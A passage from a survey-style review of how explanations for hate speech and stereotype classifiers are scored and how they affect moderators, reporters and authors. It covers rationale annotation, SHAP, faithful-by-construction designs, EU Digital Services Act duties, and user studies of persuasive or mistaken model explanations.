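| 3 | Hateful | illegal, immigration, islamic, progressives, globalists |

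Annotators 1 and 3 have an IOU of 0.83, while annotators 2 and 3 have 0.44. A majority vote keeps exactly the words that annotator 1 marked. It drops "idiot", the only plain insult in the post. That word is a good reason for annotator 2's choice of "offensive" over "hateful".

Researchers can also combine the marks by keeping every word that anyone marked, or grade each word by the share of annotators who marked it. With grades, "immigration" gets 1 and "idiot" gets 0.33. An SRA model trained on majority marks highlighted annotator 1's words and labelled the post hateful. One trained on grades highlighted all nine words and labelled the post offensive, with a probability of 0.7. Graded and combined marks generally gave better plausibility scores in the experiments, though no method was best on every measure.

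People still disagreed when asked to rate the highlights directly. Five people scored a model's highlights on 40 HateXplain posts, using a scale of 1 to 5. One post jokes that girls should join the Boy Scouts so that they can bring the boys sandwiches "like real women". The model highlighted "joining", "real" and "women", among other words, but not "sandwiches". Ratings of the plausibility of these highlights ranged from 1 to 4. The raters also scored faithfulness by guessing whether removing the highlighted words would change the prediction, which a researcher can test by removing the words and running the classifier.

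*X-MuTeST* used training to reduce disagreement between annotators. Three annotators per language marked words in Hindi, Telugu and English posts, and their initial agreement was between 61% and 80%. After more guidance sessions they marked the posts again, and overall kappa reached 0.83 for Hindi, 0.81 for Telugu and 0.85 for English. This is the prescriptive approach to annotation, applied to words instead of labels. These marks give a model a clearer target, but agreement after coaching is weak evidence of which words other readers would pick.

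The X-MuTeST method finds important words by running the classifier on single words, pairs and triples from the post and comparing each result with the result for the whole post. The final highlights combine these words with a list from Llama 3.1, which makes them less faithful in principle, because a word from Llama's list appears even if it had no effect on the classifier's result.

On the Hindi posts, a model could highlight plausible words and still detect hate speech poorly. Llama 3.1 labelled only 51.7% of the posts correctly. Always answering "not hateful" would score about 66% if the test set has the same share of harmless posts as the whole dataset. Yet Llama's highlighted words had a token-F1 of 0.426, almost equal to the 0.434 of the full X-MuTeST system, which labelled 87.5% of posts correctly. The general-purpose models also missed idioms. In a post saying that dogs are allowed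 to bark, they picked out "dogs" but not the Hindi words for barking or taking offence, which the annotators had marked as insulting.

### Scoring written explanations

Written explanations are harder to score, because two correct ones may share no words. ROUGE-L, which Sap and colleagues used to score implied statements, finds the longest series of words that appears in the same order in both texts. It then calculates the fraction of each text that the series makes up and takes the harmonic mean of the two fractions.

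| Generated statement | Correct | ROUGE-L |
|---|---|---|
| women are less qualified | Yes | 1.00 |
| female candidates lack the necessary skills | Yes | 0 |
| women are more qualified | No | 0.75 |

The correct paraphrase scores zero, while the statement with the opposite meaning scores well because it shares three of its four words with the annotators' version. Several human statements for each post help, because a paraphrase is more likely to resemble one of them. But an average such as the 46.5 that Sap and colleagues' model scored still doesn't separate wrong statements from correct ones that are worded differently.

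A language model used as a grader can recognise paraphrases. *SMARTER* (2025) used GPT-4o-mini to judge whether each explanation logically supported its label, and more than 96% did on the three test sets. One of the researchers independently judged 150 of the cases and agreed with the grader almost perfectly (a kappa of 0.92).

That check tests whether the explanation is consistent with the label, but not whether it is accurate. If a model labels "It's a myth that women can't drive" a stereotype and explains that the author thinks women can't drive, the explanation fully supports the label, but both are wrong. To check accuracy, the grader would also need to see the post and answer a question about it, such as whether the author endorses the claim.

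Graders asked for an overall rating, as GPT-4 was for HARE, also tend to favour longer text. A researcher can test for this by adding sentences that contain no new information and checking whether the rating rises. Length is less likely to affect answers to narrow yes-or-no questions.

### Changing the text

To test whether a written explanation is faithful, a researcher can change the part of the post that it cites and run the classifier again. Suppose the classifier labels "Immigrants are parasites" as hateful and explains that "parasites" is dehumanising. If the post still gets that label after the researcher changes "parasites" to "dentists", the comparison with parasites was not necessary for the label. The researcher can also change words that the explanation does not mention.

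| Did the label change? | Did the explanation cite the changed words? | What this suggests |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | The explanation named something that mattered |
| Yes | No | The explanation left out something that mattered |
| No | Yes | The cited words were unnecessary, or other words were enough without them |
| No | No | Little about the explanation |

The new explanation matters as well as the new label. If the label for "Immigrants are dentists" changes to "not hateful" but the explanation still mentions a dehumanising comparison, the model's explanations depend little on the post's content.

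Such tests work best when the reason lies in a few replaceable words. No single word in "we shouldn't lower our standards to hire more women" carries the stereotype. Changing "women" to "people" removes both the implied statement and the identity word, so a change in the label would not show which one the classifier had used. A better edit would keep "women" and change the rest, as in "we should advertise more widely to hire more women". Even when the label and explanation change together, the test shows only that they are consistent with each other, because something the explanation doesn't mention could have caused both changes.

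If a model writes its explanation before its label, a researcher can also change the explanation and see whether the label changes too. This tests whether the written reasoning affects the verdict, which Na also studied in guard models using resampling and probe measurements.

### Asking a model to defend its reasons

The difficulty of writing good edits is one reason why Mothilal, Roy and colleagues (2025), in *Argument-Based Consistency in Toxicity Explanations of LLMs*, took a different approach. They asked a model whether a text is toxic and why, then questioned it about its own reasons:

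1. They asked whether the listed reasons were enough, or whether it needed more from the text or from outside knowledge.
2. If the model had called the text toxic, they showed it one reason at a time and asked whether that reason was enough by itself.
3. If it had called the text non-toxic, they left out one reason at a time and asked whether the rest needed adding to.

The study tested three Llama models, with 3, 8 and 70 billion parameters, and Ministral-8B on five datasets, including HateXplain and ToxiGen. All four models gave plausible reasons at first. Llama-70B stood by its full list of reasons for over 90% of texts. Llama-8B said its list was enough for 40% to 60% of texts, yet added more reasons at least 80% of the time. In the whole study, Ministral said only three times that its reasons were enough, and it often repeated its verdict instead of answering the question.

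The models did worse on single reasons. Mothilal and colleagues score each one as

RS = w × C × (1 − I)

Here w is 1 if the model answers that the reason is enough, 0.5 if it is doubtful and 0.1 if it answers no. C is the model's confidence in that answer, calculated from its token probabilities. I is higher when the model then adds reasons that it is confident in and that differ from the old ones. Llama-8B averaged 0.36. The other three models averaged below 0.1, including Llama-70B, which usually answered that one reason was not enough.

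A model's answer that one reason is not enough to call a text toxic may be right. Mothilal and colleagues assume that any single reason should be enough, since one violation makes a text harmful. But hate speech, as most datasets define it, needs both an attack and a group as its target. If a model lists "the post targets immigrants" and "the post calls them parasites" as separate reasons, it should label the first as not enough alone. Contradictions are better evidence of a problem. For example, Llama-8B often describes its list of reasons as complete and then extends it.

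These tests do not measure faithfulness directly, because a model's answers could be consistent with an invented reason. Mothilal and colleagues also had no independent standard for checking their scores, and the models they tested are smaller and older than current ones. But moderators have little basis for relying on a model's reasons if its own answers are inconsistent with them.

### Classifiers that receive only the extracted words

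A developer can instead guarantee part of faithfulness through the design of the system. Jain, Pinter and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to Faithfully Rationalize by Construction*, start from the problem that an encoder mixes information from every word into the vector for each word. A high attention weight on "women" may therefore reflect the words around it. Their method, FRESH, uses separate models:

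1. A support model trains on full texts and their labels. It gives each word an importance score, for example from its attention weights.
2. An extractor keeps the highest-scoring words, up to a fixed share of the text.
3. A new classifier trains on the extracted words alone and receives nothing else in use.

The importance scores don't have to be faithful to the support model, because the support model does not produce the final label. The final classifier receives only what the extractor passes on. "Faithful by construction" means that no discarded word entered the final classifier's calculation.

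How much accuracy a classifier loses when it is given only part of a text depends on the text. On movie reviews averaging 728 words, a classifier given 30% of the words had an F1 of 0.94, compared with 0.95 for the full text. On single sentences averaging 17 words, a classifier given 20% of the words had an F1 of 0.81, compared with 0.90 for the full text. Social media posts are closer in length to the sentences, so a moderation system would probably lose more accuracy than a system for reviews.

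The guarantee also doesn't explain why the extractor selected those words. If the extractor omits "myth" from "It's a myth that women can't drive", the highlights are faithful to the classifier but misrepresent the post.

Which words the extractor selects can also carry information that the words themselves don't. The support model reads the whole text and is trained to predict the label, so its scores may lead the extractor to select different kinds of words from hateful and harmless posts, and the final classifier could learn to use that difference. Jain and colleagues acknowledge that their method doesn't readily show why the extractor selected a passage or how the classifier uses it.

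*Towards Interpretable Hate Speech Detection using Large Language Model-extracted Rationales* (Nirmal, Bhattacharjee et al., 2024) adapted the idea to hate speech. In its system, SHIELD, GPT-3.5 lists the words and phrases in a post that promote hatred. BERT turns the list into a vector, HateBERT turns the full post into another, and a small network predicts the label from both.

SHIELD is not guaranteed to be faithful by construction, although Nirmal and colleagues describe it that way. Its network receives the full post as well as GPT-3.5's list, so it could ignore the list. On four of five datasets, SHIELD's accuracy was within about one percentage point of that of HateBERT alone, which is consistent with the network ignoring the list. On the fifth, a set of Twitter posts, SHIELD scored 64% and HateBERT 56%, so the list may have helped there. Swapping in the list from a different post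 and counting how often the label changes would show how much the network uses the list.

### Attribution methods as a check

An attribution method gives each word a number for its contribution to a classifier's score. LIME is one such method, and SHAP is another. SHAP borrows the Shapley value from game theory, a way of dividing a payoff among players by their average contribution over every order in which they could join. *When Explanations Cannot Be Read* (2026) describes how it treats the words as the players and the score as the payoff. For word i in a text with the set of words N, the value is

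φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! (|N| − |S| − 1)! / |N|! ] × [ f(S ∪ {i}) − f(S) ]

where the sum runs over every set S of the other words, and f(S) is the score when only the words in S are present.

Suppose a classifier is given "Immigrants are parasites" and, ignoring "are", its score is 0.10 with neither word, 0.60 with "immigrants" alone, 0.50 with "parasites" alone and 0.90 with both. Adding "immigrants" raises the score by 0.50 if it is added first and by 0.40 if it is added second, so its SHAP value is the average, 0.45. The value of "parasites" is the average of 0.40 and 0.30, or 0.35. The two values add up to 0.80, the difference between the scores with both words and with neither. A post of 23 tokens has more than eight million possible subsets, so SHAP programs estimate the values from a sample of them.

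A developer can use these numbers to check a written explanation. Suppose the explanation is that the post dehumanises immigrants by calling them parasites. The SHAP values show that "parasites" mattered, but "immigrants" mattered more, and that word alone gives a score of 0.60, above the usual threshold. The explanation mentions immigrants only as the target, so it leaves out the classifier's reliance on the word itself, a shortcut that would also lead it to flag harmless posts. The developer can confirm this by running the classifier on "Immigrants opened a bakery".

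Attribution scores the words of the post, so it can't confirm that the classifier inferred what the post implies. For the post about hiring standards, SHAP might give high values to "lower", "standards" and "women". A classifier that has picked up the implied stereotype could produce those values, but so could one that flags any complaint containing "women". For an explanation-first model, attribution also has to cover the words of the explanation, because the label depends on them too.

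Attribution methods can agree on which words raised a classifier's score even if those words are bad reasons to flag the text. Developers of stereotype detectors have nevertheless often treated such agreement as reassuring. For example, *Towards Auditing Large Language Models*, which introduced the MGSD dataset, takes consistent results from several methods as proof that its classifier uses relevant text features.

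King, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *HEARTS*, apply SHAP and LIME to a stereotype detector trained on EMGSD, an extended dataset of 57,201 sentences. They consider explanations especially important for stereotypes because judgements vary with culture and personal perspective. *CALM* (2026) compares the two methods on the EMGSD test set with a different model and finds that both give high values to words such as "terrorist", "criminals" and "sexist". The comparison covers only the 50 words with the highest average values across the two methods, which favours words on which they agree. It also averages values over many sentences, whereas a moderator needs accurate values for the particular sentence being reviewed.

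Attribution methods can disagree about the same text. Dhara and Sheth (2026), in *Beyond Accuracy*, trained RoBERTa on 20,000 comments from news websites and compared SHAP with Integrated Gradients. Integrated Gradients moves the input gradually from a blank text to the real one and adds up how sensitive the score is to each token along the way. SHAP tended to credit a few explicit words, while Integrated Gradients spread the credit more widely. For one harmless comment, the top tokens under Integrated Gradients included "to" and "http".

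The SHAP results helped diagnose errors. RoBERTa wrongly flagged a sarcastic comment about "Lady" Hillary looking down on the "poor, deplorable masses", and SHAP attributed the flag mostly to isolated negative words. The overall accuracy of 94% does not reveal this kind of fault, and is only slightly better than the 92% that labelling every comment harmless would have scored. Dhara and Sheth examined only a handful of comments and did not test faithfulness, so their comparison cannot show which method to believe when the two disagree. Removing the words that each method ranks highest and comparing the drops in score would give some evidence.

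### Invented harms and repeated stereotypes

An explanation can contain the same errors it is meant to expose. When GPT-3.5 extracted hateful features for SHIELD, it returned "black" and "muslims" from a tweet that begins "show me the black muslims", and "jews", "black people" and "white people" from other posts. These words name groups and are not hateful in themselves. A classifier trained on such lists may learn from the explanations, as well as from the labels, to treat identity words as signs of hate.

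Nirmal and colleagues measured how far the words GPT-3.5 listed overlapped with those the HateXplain annotators marked, but they did not count how often this error occurred. Overlap is a poor test for it because annotators often mark the group's name too, since it identifies the target. "Muslims" can therefore count as a correct highlight even if the model has listed it as a term of abuse.

The number of false positives gives a rough idea of how often explanations could describe harms that aren't in the text. In the earlier example of a platform with 10,000 posts, 480 of the 840 flags were wrong. If 96% of the explanations supported their labels, as in *SMARTER*, about 460 would argue for a stereotype that the post does not contain. Better agreement between explanations and labels would raise that number, which would fall only if there were fewer wrong flags or if explanations contradicted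 their labels more often.

A platform could measure the rate directly by having annotators compare a sample of explanations with the posts. For each explanation, they would answer:

- Does the post refer to the group that the explanation names?
- Does the post state or imply the claim that the explanation attributes to it?
- Does the author endorse the claim, or only quote, report or reject it?

The platform should report results separately for correct flags, wrong flags and unflagged posts, because an average over mostly correct flags would hide the errors. The sample should include plenty of counterspeech and quotations, because the question about endorsement matters most for them.

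Explanations that repeat stereotypes need a different check, because an accurate explanation often has to state the stereotype. "The post implies that women are less qualified" attributes the belief to the post, while "women are less qualified" asserts it. A stereotype detector run on the explanations would flag many good ones, for the same reason that detectors flag counterspeech. Annotators would need to judge whether the explanation presents the belief as the post's or as a fact, and whether the post expressed it at all. The Social Bias Frames model's output "black people are trash" fails both checks, because it asserts a stereotype that the annotators had not found in the post.

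## What explanations do for the people who read them

An explanation can be accurate, plausible and faithful to the classifier and still be useless to its reader. To find out whether it helps, researchers have to give it to people and measure what they decide, how long they take and how often they repeat the system's mistakes.

### Four kinds of reader

Different readers need different things from an explanation. The table's example is "No Muslim deserves to die", a harmless post that a detector might flag as a threat.

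| Reader | What they decide | What would help them with this post |
|---|---|---|
| Moderator | Whether to remove the post | A pointer to the word "No", which reverses the meaning |
| Author | Whether to appeal, and how | The rule the platform applied and the words that supposedly broke it |
| Person who reports posts | Whether to report it, and under which category | The difference between a threat and a statement against violence |
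| Auditor | Whether the system often makes this mistake | The error rate on such posts and the real cause of the high scores |

Moderators can work without a faithful explanation, meaning one that reflects why the classifier flagged the post, because they are judging only the post. Auditors are judging the classifier, so they need a faithful explanation. A sensible-sounding reason can hide the classifier's reliance on the word "Muslim".

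### What EU law requires

The European Union's Digital Services Act gives some of these readers a legal right to reasons. The Act has applied to all online intermediaries in the EU since 17 February 2024 (European Sources Online) and is in force (EUR-Lex, 2026).

Article 16, in the text published by the Council of the European Union, covers people who report posts. Hosting services must let anyone notify them of content that the person considers illegal, and must make it easy to include:

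- a "sufficiently substantiated explanation" of why the content is illegal
- its exact location, such as a web address
- the reporter's name and email address, except for certain offences
- a statement that the reporter believes the notice to be accurate and complete

The quality of the reporter's explanation can affect a host's legal liability. A host is not liable for illegal content that it does not know about. A notice gives it that knowledge if a diligent host could recognise the illegality from the notice without a detailed legal examination. The host must then act quickly or risk losing its protection from liability. It must also tell the reporter what it decided, how to challenge the decision and whether it used automated means.

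Article 17 covers the author. A host that removes or demotes a post, stops payments or suspends an account must send a "clear and specific statement of reasons". This duty applies to breaches of the platform's own rules as well as to illegal content, which matters for stereotypes because many of them are legal. The statement must include:

- what the host has done and, where relevant, for how long and in which territory
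- the facts and circumstances it relied on
- whether it used automated means to find the post or make the decision
- the law or rule in question, and why the post breaks it
- how the author can challenge the decision

For the post about lowering standards to hire more women, a platform could write that it removed the post under its rule against stereotypes because the post implies that women are less qualified. It could add that an automated system found the post, a moderator confirmed the decision and the author can appeal. Sending only the text of the rule would not be enough.

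The Act does not require the host to explain how its classifier calculated a score. But a host that removes a post automatically and then has another model invent a reason may be misstating the facts it relied on.

Authors and people who report text can also complain to an online platform, free of charge, for at least six months after a decision. Qualified staff must supervise the outcome, so the platform cannot fully automate it. Anyone whose complaint fails can take the dispute to an independent body, but its decision does not bind either side. Small platforms are exempt from these complaint rules.

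Auditors can use the yearly public reports required by Article 15, which must include indicators of the accuracy and possible error rate of automated moderation. Online platforms also send their statements of reasons to a public database run by the European Commission. According to *Record Sufficiency* (2026), studies of this database have found large differences in what platforms submit. *Improving Regulatory Oversight in Online Content Moderation* (2025) notes that platforms often omit key information from their reports, such as whether users can appeal. Differences an auditor finds between two platforms may therefore reflect how they report rather than how they moderate content.

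### Correct and incorrect explanations

In *BIASX*, Zhang, Nanduri and colleagues (2023) tested whether written explanations help people notice implied stereotypes. They asked 454 crowd workers to act as moderators and judge the same 30 posts from SBIC. Ten posts were easy, ten were toxic but hard to recognise, and ten were harmless but looked toxic. A trained encoder had mislabelled the hard posts, and at least two of the researchers had agreed that each was hard but had a clear correct answer.

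The researchers randomly assigned each worker to one of four conditions:

1. no explanation
2. the name of the targeted group only
3. an explanation written by GPT-3.5, which had seen six examples
4. an explanation written by the researchers, whom the paper calls experts

Explanations for toxic posts gave the targeted group and the implied stereotype, while those for harmless posts gave the reason the post only looked toxic. For example, the explanation for an angry complaint about the rain was that it "uses profanity without prejudice or hate".

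Zhang and colleagues report that, on the hard toxic posts, the expert explanations raised accuracy by 7.2 percentage points and the machine-written ones by 2.4. They attribute the difference to errors in the machine's explanations.

| Posts | Correct GPT-3.5 explanations | Workers' accuracy with GPT-3.5 | Workers' accuracy with experts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hard toxic | 60% | 56.4% | 64.1% |
| Hard harmless | 90% | 77.7% | 80.1% |
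| Easy | 100% | 98.0% | 97.0% |

Judging by these figures, GPT-3.5 probably helped even less with hard toxic posts than the reported gain of 2.4 points. If the experts raised accuracy by 7.2 points to 64.1%, workers without explanations must have scored 56.9%, which is 0.5 points above the 56.4% with GPT-3.5. For the hard harmless posts, where the experts' gain was 7.7 points, the same calculation gives GPT-3.5 a gain of 5.3. The average of −0.5 and 5.3 is 2.4, so the reported gain probably covers both kinds of hard post.

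Two of the posts show how an average can hide large effects in opposite directions. One contained a subtle stereotype about transgender people, and 60.3% of the workers without explanations failed to flag it. GPT-3.5's explanation raised accuracy on that post by 20.5 percentage points, and the experts' explanation raised it by 18.4. GPT-3.5 explained that another toxic post was harmless. Only 39.8% of the workers who read this explanation judged the post correctly, compared with 55.4% of those who read none.

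Workers did not seem to notice the difference in quality. About 77% of those given GPT-3.5's explanations and 78% of those given the experts' agreed that the explanations made them more aware of subtle stereotypes. A platform that only asks its moderators whether they find explanations helpful could therefore miss that many of the explanations are wrong.

The choice of posts also limits how far the gains would carry over to a platform. A detector like the one used to pick the hard toxic posts would miss them, so a moderator would see them only if a user reported them. An explanation based on that detector's label would then give reasons for the wrong label. The experts' explanations helped because the experts knew whether each post was toxic.

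### Arguments for either label

In *Evaluating GPT-3 Generated Explanations for Hateful Content Moderation*, Wang, Hee and colleagues (2023) tested persuasion directly by having GPT-3 explain why each of 100 tweets was hateful and, separately, why it was not, so that it argued for both the right and the wrong label. The tweets came from HateXplain, with 25 for each possible split among its three annotators, from unanimously normal to unanimously hateful. Across the whole study, 2,400 people in the United States rated how hateful the tweets were, from 1 to 5. Each combination of tweet and explanation received three ratings.

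The table shows the average ratings with GPT-3's short explanations.

| What people read with the tweet | Non-hateful tweets | Hateful tweets |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 3.16 | 3.96 |
| An argument that it is hateful | 3.64 | 3.94 |
| An argument that it is not hateful | 2.73 | 3.57 |
| Both arguments | 3.14 | 3.97 |

People's ratings moved towards whichever side GPT-3 argued, except when it argued that hateful tweets, which already had high ratings, were hateful. When people read both arguments, their average ratings stayed almost the same as without any explanation. Showing both sides therefore prevented most of the persuasion, but it did not help people tell hateful tweets from non-hateful ones. The average ratings for the two groups were 0.80 apart without explanations and 0.83 apart with both.

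Wang and colleagues also counted how often the majority verdict on a tweet changed when raters saw an explanation, and report that the explanations caused people to misjudge about 20% of the tweets. This figure probably exaggerates the harm, because different people rated the tweets with and without explanations, and three people are too few for a stable majority. If each person had an 80% chance of calling a tweet hateful, two separate groups of three would reach different verdicts about 19% of the time even without explanations. The experiment had no second group without explanations to measure this chance variation. The shifts in average ratings are better evidence of persuasion because they follow the direction of the argument.

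A Twitter user wrote that Twitter should ban Nazis before worrying about the user's own tweets. People who saw this tweet without an explanation rated it 2, 2 and 4, so the majority considered it non-hateful. GPT-3 generated an explanation that called the tweet hateful because it played down Nazi ideology, which is nearly the opposite of what the tweet meant. People who read this explanation rated the tweet 4, 1 and 4, which changed the majority verdict to hateful.

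GPT-3 also wrote longer arguments that reasoned step by step, and showing both sides in this form changed fewer verdicts than showing both short arguments. But the long pair averaged 173 words, compared with 75 for the short pair, and 69 of the 300 people who received the long pair did not scroll to the end. Verdicts changed less often once the researchers excluded those 69, although people who read to the end may also be more careful in general. A moderator with hundreds of posts to judge might also skip the second argument, and then the first would have the same effect as a one-sided explanation.

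### Professional moderators and speed

Crowd workers have little experience with a platform's rules and may be easier to persuade than people who apply them every day. Calabrese and colleagues tested 25 professional moderators at Snapchat. Each judged 800 posts without explanations, 800 with the text of the relevant policy rule, and 800 with tags marking the target and the abusive words. The order varied between moderators, and nobody saw the same post twice.

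Tagged words cut the average time per post by 7.4%, from 18.14 seconds to 16.80. Over 1,000 posts, that would save about 22 minutes from a total of just over five hours. The policy text made no measurable difference to speed. Most moderators already know the policy, and 20 of the 25 said they looked at the text only when in doubt, while three ignored it altogether.

Calabrese and colleagues used explanations from human annotations, which they edited to add errors, because the best available model for tagging posts had an F1 of about 53% and its mistakes would have hidden any benefit of correct tags. Each set of 800 posts contained 640 violations with correct explanations, 80 violations with wrong explanations, and 80 harmless posts presented as violations. One wrong explanation tagged the author's "trans boyfriend" as the target of a post that attacked Muslim countries. The time saving therefore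 applies to a system that explains 80% of posts correctly, which no available model could do when the study appeared in 2024.

Neither kind of explanation significantly changed the moderators' accuracy, even on posts with wrong explanations. The 80 harmless posts are the ones that test whether moderators were misled, because a moderator who believes the wrong tags on a post that breaks the policy still reaches the right verdict. Accuracy is also an imperfect measure because Calabrese and colleagues compared the professional moderators' decisions with labels from crowd workers.

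Nine of the 25 moderators became significantly faster with tags, 13 did not change and three became slower. Those three had all started with the tagged posts, when they were still getting used to material unlike their normal work. In a survey afterwards, 21 of the 25 preferred the tags to the other two formats.

In BIASX, by contrast, explanations raised the median time per post from 10.6 seconds to about 15. Written explanations add text to read, whereas tags mark words that a moderator has to read anyway. Reading time can't be the whole reason, though, because workers who saw only the name of the targeted group also took about four seconds longer. They did not become more accurate, and 56% of them found the task mentally demanding, compared with 41% of those who saw full explanations. They may have spent the extra time trying to work out what the post implied about the group.

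Tags are probably better when particular words are offensive, but moderators may need a written explanation for an implied stereotype, even though it slows them down. Calabrese and colleagues asked moderators what made posts hard to judge in their normal work, and they named slang, unfamiliar words and symbols, and missing cultural context. Explaining a term in a short note could resolve that kind of doubt without arguing for a verdict.

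### One recommendation or several options

*AI at the Front Lines of Platform Governance* (Sekwenz, Biswas and colleagues, 2026) compared two ways of presenting advice to people reporting illegal content. In the experiment, 450 people living in Germany used an imitation social network. Each looked through 12 posts, two of which were illegal under German law, and had to report the illegal ones under the correct legal category and explain why.

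The participants were split into three equal groups. The first had no AI help. The second saw a single recommended category, already highlighted, with a short reason for it. The third saw arguments for and against several categories, with none selected in advance. In both AI groups, the advice was correct for one illegal post and deliberately wrong for the other. The wrong advice favoured the same category in both groups.

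| | One recommendation with a reason | Arguments for and against several |
|---|---|---|
| Correct category when the AI was right | 86.7% | 82.0% |
| Correct category when the AI was wrong | 46.0% | 74.0% |
| Median decision time when the AI was right | 204 seconds | 236 seconds |

The 28-point difference when the AI was wrong is large and statistically reliable, but the 4.7-point difference when it was right could be due to chance. If we take both at face value, the better design depends on how often the AI is right. If that share is q, accuracy is 0.867q + 0.460(1 − q) with the single recommendation and 0.820q + 0.740(1 − q) with the arguments. They are equal when q is about 0.86. A platform whose AI is right less often than that would get more accurate reports with the arguments, though each report would take about half a minute longer.

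Sekwenz and colleagues compared wrong categories that were close to the right one, such as incitement to crime instead of hate speech, with ones that had nothing to do with the post. The close categories misled people most, and that was also where the arguments helped most. Readers could often reject an irrelevant category even when the AI recommended it without arguments.

The experiment does not show that the arguments themselves made the difference. One group saw a single recommendation highlighted in advance, while the other had to choose a category, and many of the competing categories had only weak or placeholder arguments. Some of the benefit may therefore have come from not preselecting an answer. A third version, with one recommendation and its reason but nothing preselected, would help separate the two effects.

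Neither design improved the reasons people wrote in their reports. Two trained annotators scored the reasons on coverage of the legal requirements, depth of argument and whether they considered a proportionate response. The scores did not differ reliably between the three groups. According to the paper's abstract, a single recommendation can make people's reasons worse, but the detailed results do not support this. The reporting form everyone used already had prompts to mark the relevant parts of the law and the evidence in the post, which may have left little room for improvement.

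Choosing the right category also did not make people more restrained. When the wrong advice pointed to an overly broad category, 91.7% of the people who saw several arguments chose a severe action such as removal, compared with 81.5% of those who saw one recommendation. This difference could be due to chance. The experiment can't show whether either design reduces false reports, because the researchers excluded people who reported harmless posts.

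### Pointing out what another judge missed

Another approach is to tell readers only what they are likely to have overlooked. Guo, Hartline and colleagues (2026), in *COMPLLLM*, trained a language model to add information to a judgement that someone else had already made:

1. A language model lists features of the training conversations, such as "promotes violence" or "offers a safe alternative".
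2. A statistical model estimates how much each feature helps to predict the correct label once the existing judgement is known.
3. COMPLLLM learns to report the smallest set of features that are present in the text and improve the prediction most. It gets no reward for naming a feature that isn't there.

For example, pointing out a conspiracy theory that the existing judges tend to miss could change the decision, but pointing out an insult adds nothing if they already catch every insult.

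In a test of the model, 232 people each read 28 conversations with a chatbot and judged whether its last reply was toxic. They always saw the judgement of one group of annotators (Asian millennial women with a college degree or higher), and they received a different kind of help for each set of seven conversations. The majority vote of all annotators counted as the correct answer.

| Additional help | Accuracy |
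|---|---|
| None | 49.8% |
| Features chosen without regard to the existing judgement | 48.0% |
| A "toxic" or "not toxic" label from an AI, without a reason | 48.2% |
| COMPLLLM's features, each with an excerpt and a one-sentence explanation | 60.9% |

COMPLLLM was the only form of help that improved decisions. The bare AI label made no difference, even though Guo and colleagues found that it carried the most useful information of any option. People relied too little on the AI here. COMPLLLM gave them an excerpt and a short explanation to check against the conversation, which may be why they used its advice more. However, the study did not test the excerpts separately from the choice of features.

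An accuracy of 60.9% is still low. The annotators' judgement shown to every participant agreed with the majority in 84.7% of the test conversations. If the conversations in the experiment were typical, participants would have been much more accurate if they had just copied that judgement. The study therefore shows that COMPLLLM's features are more helpful than a label alone, but not that people should make the final decision in this task.

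### When an explanation exposes an error

An explanation can help a reader catch an error only if it looks different when the flag is wrong. Suppose a moderator accepts a flag whenever the explanation is convincing. The odds that an accepted flag is right are then

odds after reading = odds before reading × P(convincing | right flag) / P(convincing | wrong flag)

In the earlier example of a platform with 10,000 posts, 360 of the 840 flags were right. If the explanations are convincing for 90% of right flags and 90% of wrong ones, the moderator accepts 324 right flags and 432 wrong ones. Precision is still 43%, so the explanations have persuaded the moderator without helping them tell right flags from wrong ones. If the explanations are convincing for 90% of right flags but only 30% of wrong ones, the moderator accepts 324 right flags and 144 wrong ones, and precision rises to 69%.

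In Wang and colleagues' study, people rated the persuasiveness of each short argument from 1 to 5. These ratings give an idea of how far apart the two probabilities might be.

| GPT-3's argument | Persuasiveness when right | Persuasiveness when wrong |
|---|---|---|
| The tweet is hateful | 3.60 | 3.37 |
| The tweet is not hateful | 3.03 | 2.33 |

Arguments that a tweet was hateful were rated almost as persuasive when they were wrong as when they were right. The drop was much larger for arguments that a tweet was harmless. When the arguments were written step by step, the drops were 0.11 and 0.42 respectively. A moderator might therefore learn more from a model's best defence of a flagged post than from its case against the post, because a weak defence is a sign that the flag is right. However, the ratings cover only one old model's arguments, and nobody has tested this approach in moderation.

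This also suggests why explaining only the chosen label is risky, since a reader who sees only the argument for flagging a text cannot compare it with the argument against. ARBITER generates arguments for both sides before it chooses a label, but a moderator could compare them only if the system displayed both.

The reader's knowledge also seems to matter. The Snapchat moderators knew their policy and could see the tagged words, so they could compare the two and reject a bad explanation. People reporting posts under German criminal law mostly lacked the legal knowledge to do this, and more than half of them chose a wrong category when the single recommendation was wrong. The studies differ in too many other ways to prove that expertise caused the difference. Still, a platform should be more cautious about giving one-sided explanations to new moderators or ordinary users than to experienced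 staff.

Readers can check an explanation most easily when it makes a specific claim about the text, such as what the author believes. If a classifier flags "It's a myth that women can't drive", a vague explanation such as "This post contains harmful generalisations about gender" sounds reasonable and is hard to disprove. It may persuade more people because it is less specific.

### Results from older and newer models

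The findings on persuasion in BIASX and in Wang and colleagues' study come from GPT-3 and GPT-3.5, which are much weaker than current models. No one appears to have repeated either experiment with a current model. A newer model would probably explain more than six of the ten hard toxic posts correctly, so its benefit should be closer to that of the experts. But its remaining errors could be more harmful if its explanations for wrong labels are also more persuasive. Newer models still produced many wrong flags in the tests on Bluesky posts.

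The Snapchat and German experiments are less tied to a particular model because the researchers controlled which explanations were wrong. Their results depend more on how people respond to errors, which is unlikely to change as quickly as the models do.

A recent study of question answering suggests that people still defer heavily to AI. In *AI, Take the Wheel* (2026), people answered questions with AI teammates. The teams were right 81.7% of the time, compared with about three quarters for the best AI on each team. But only 7.7% of the final answers differed from both AI responses, and people sometimes gave up a correct answer for an incorrect AI suggestion. Checking whether a post implies a stereotype is harder than checking a definite answer, so moderators may have more trouble knowing when to overrule the AI.

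None of these experiments gave an explanation to the author of a flagged post, although Article 17 requires platforms to send one. A useful statement of reasons should lead to more appeals against mistaken removals and fewer against correct ones. If it reduces both equally, it discourages appeals without helping authors tell which removals were mistaken.
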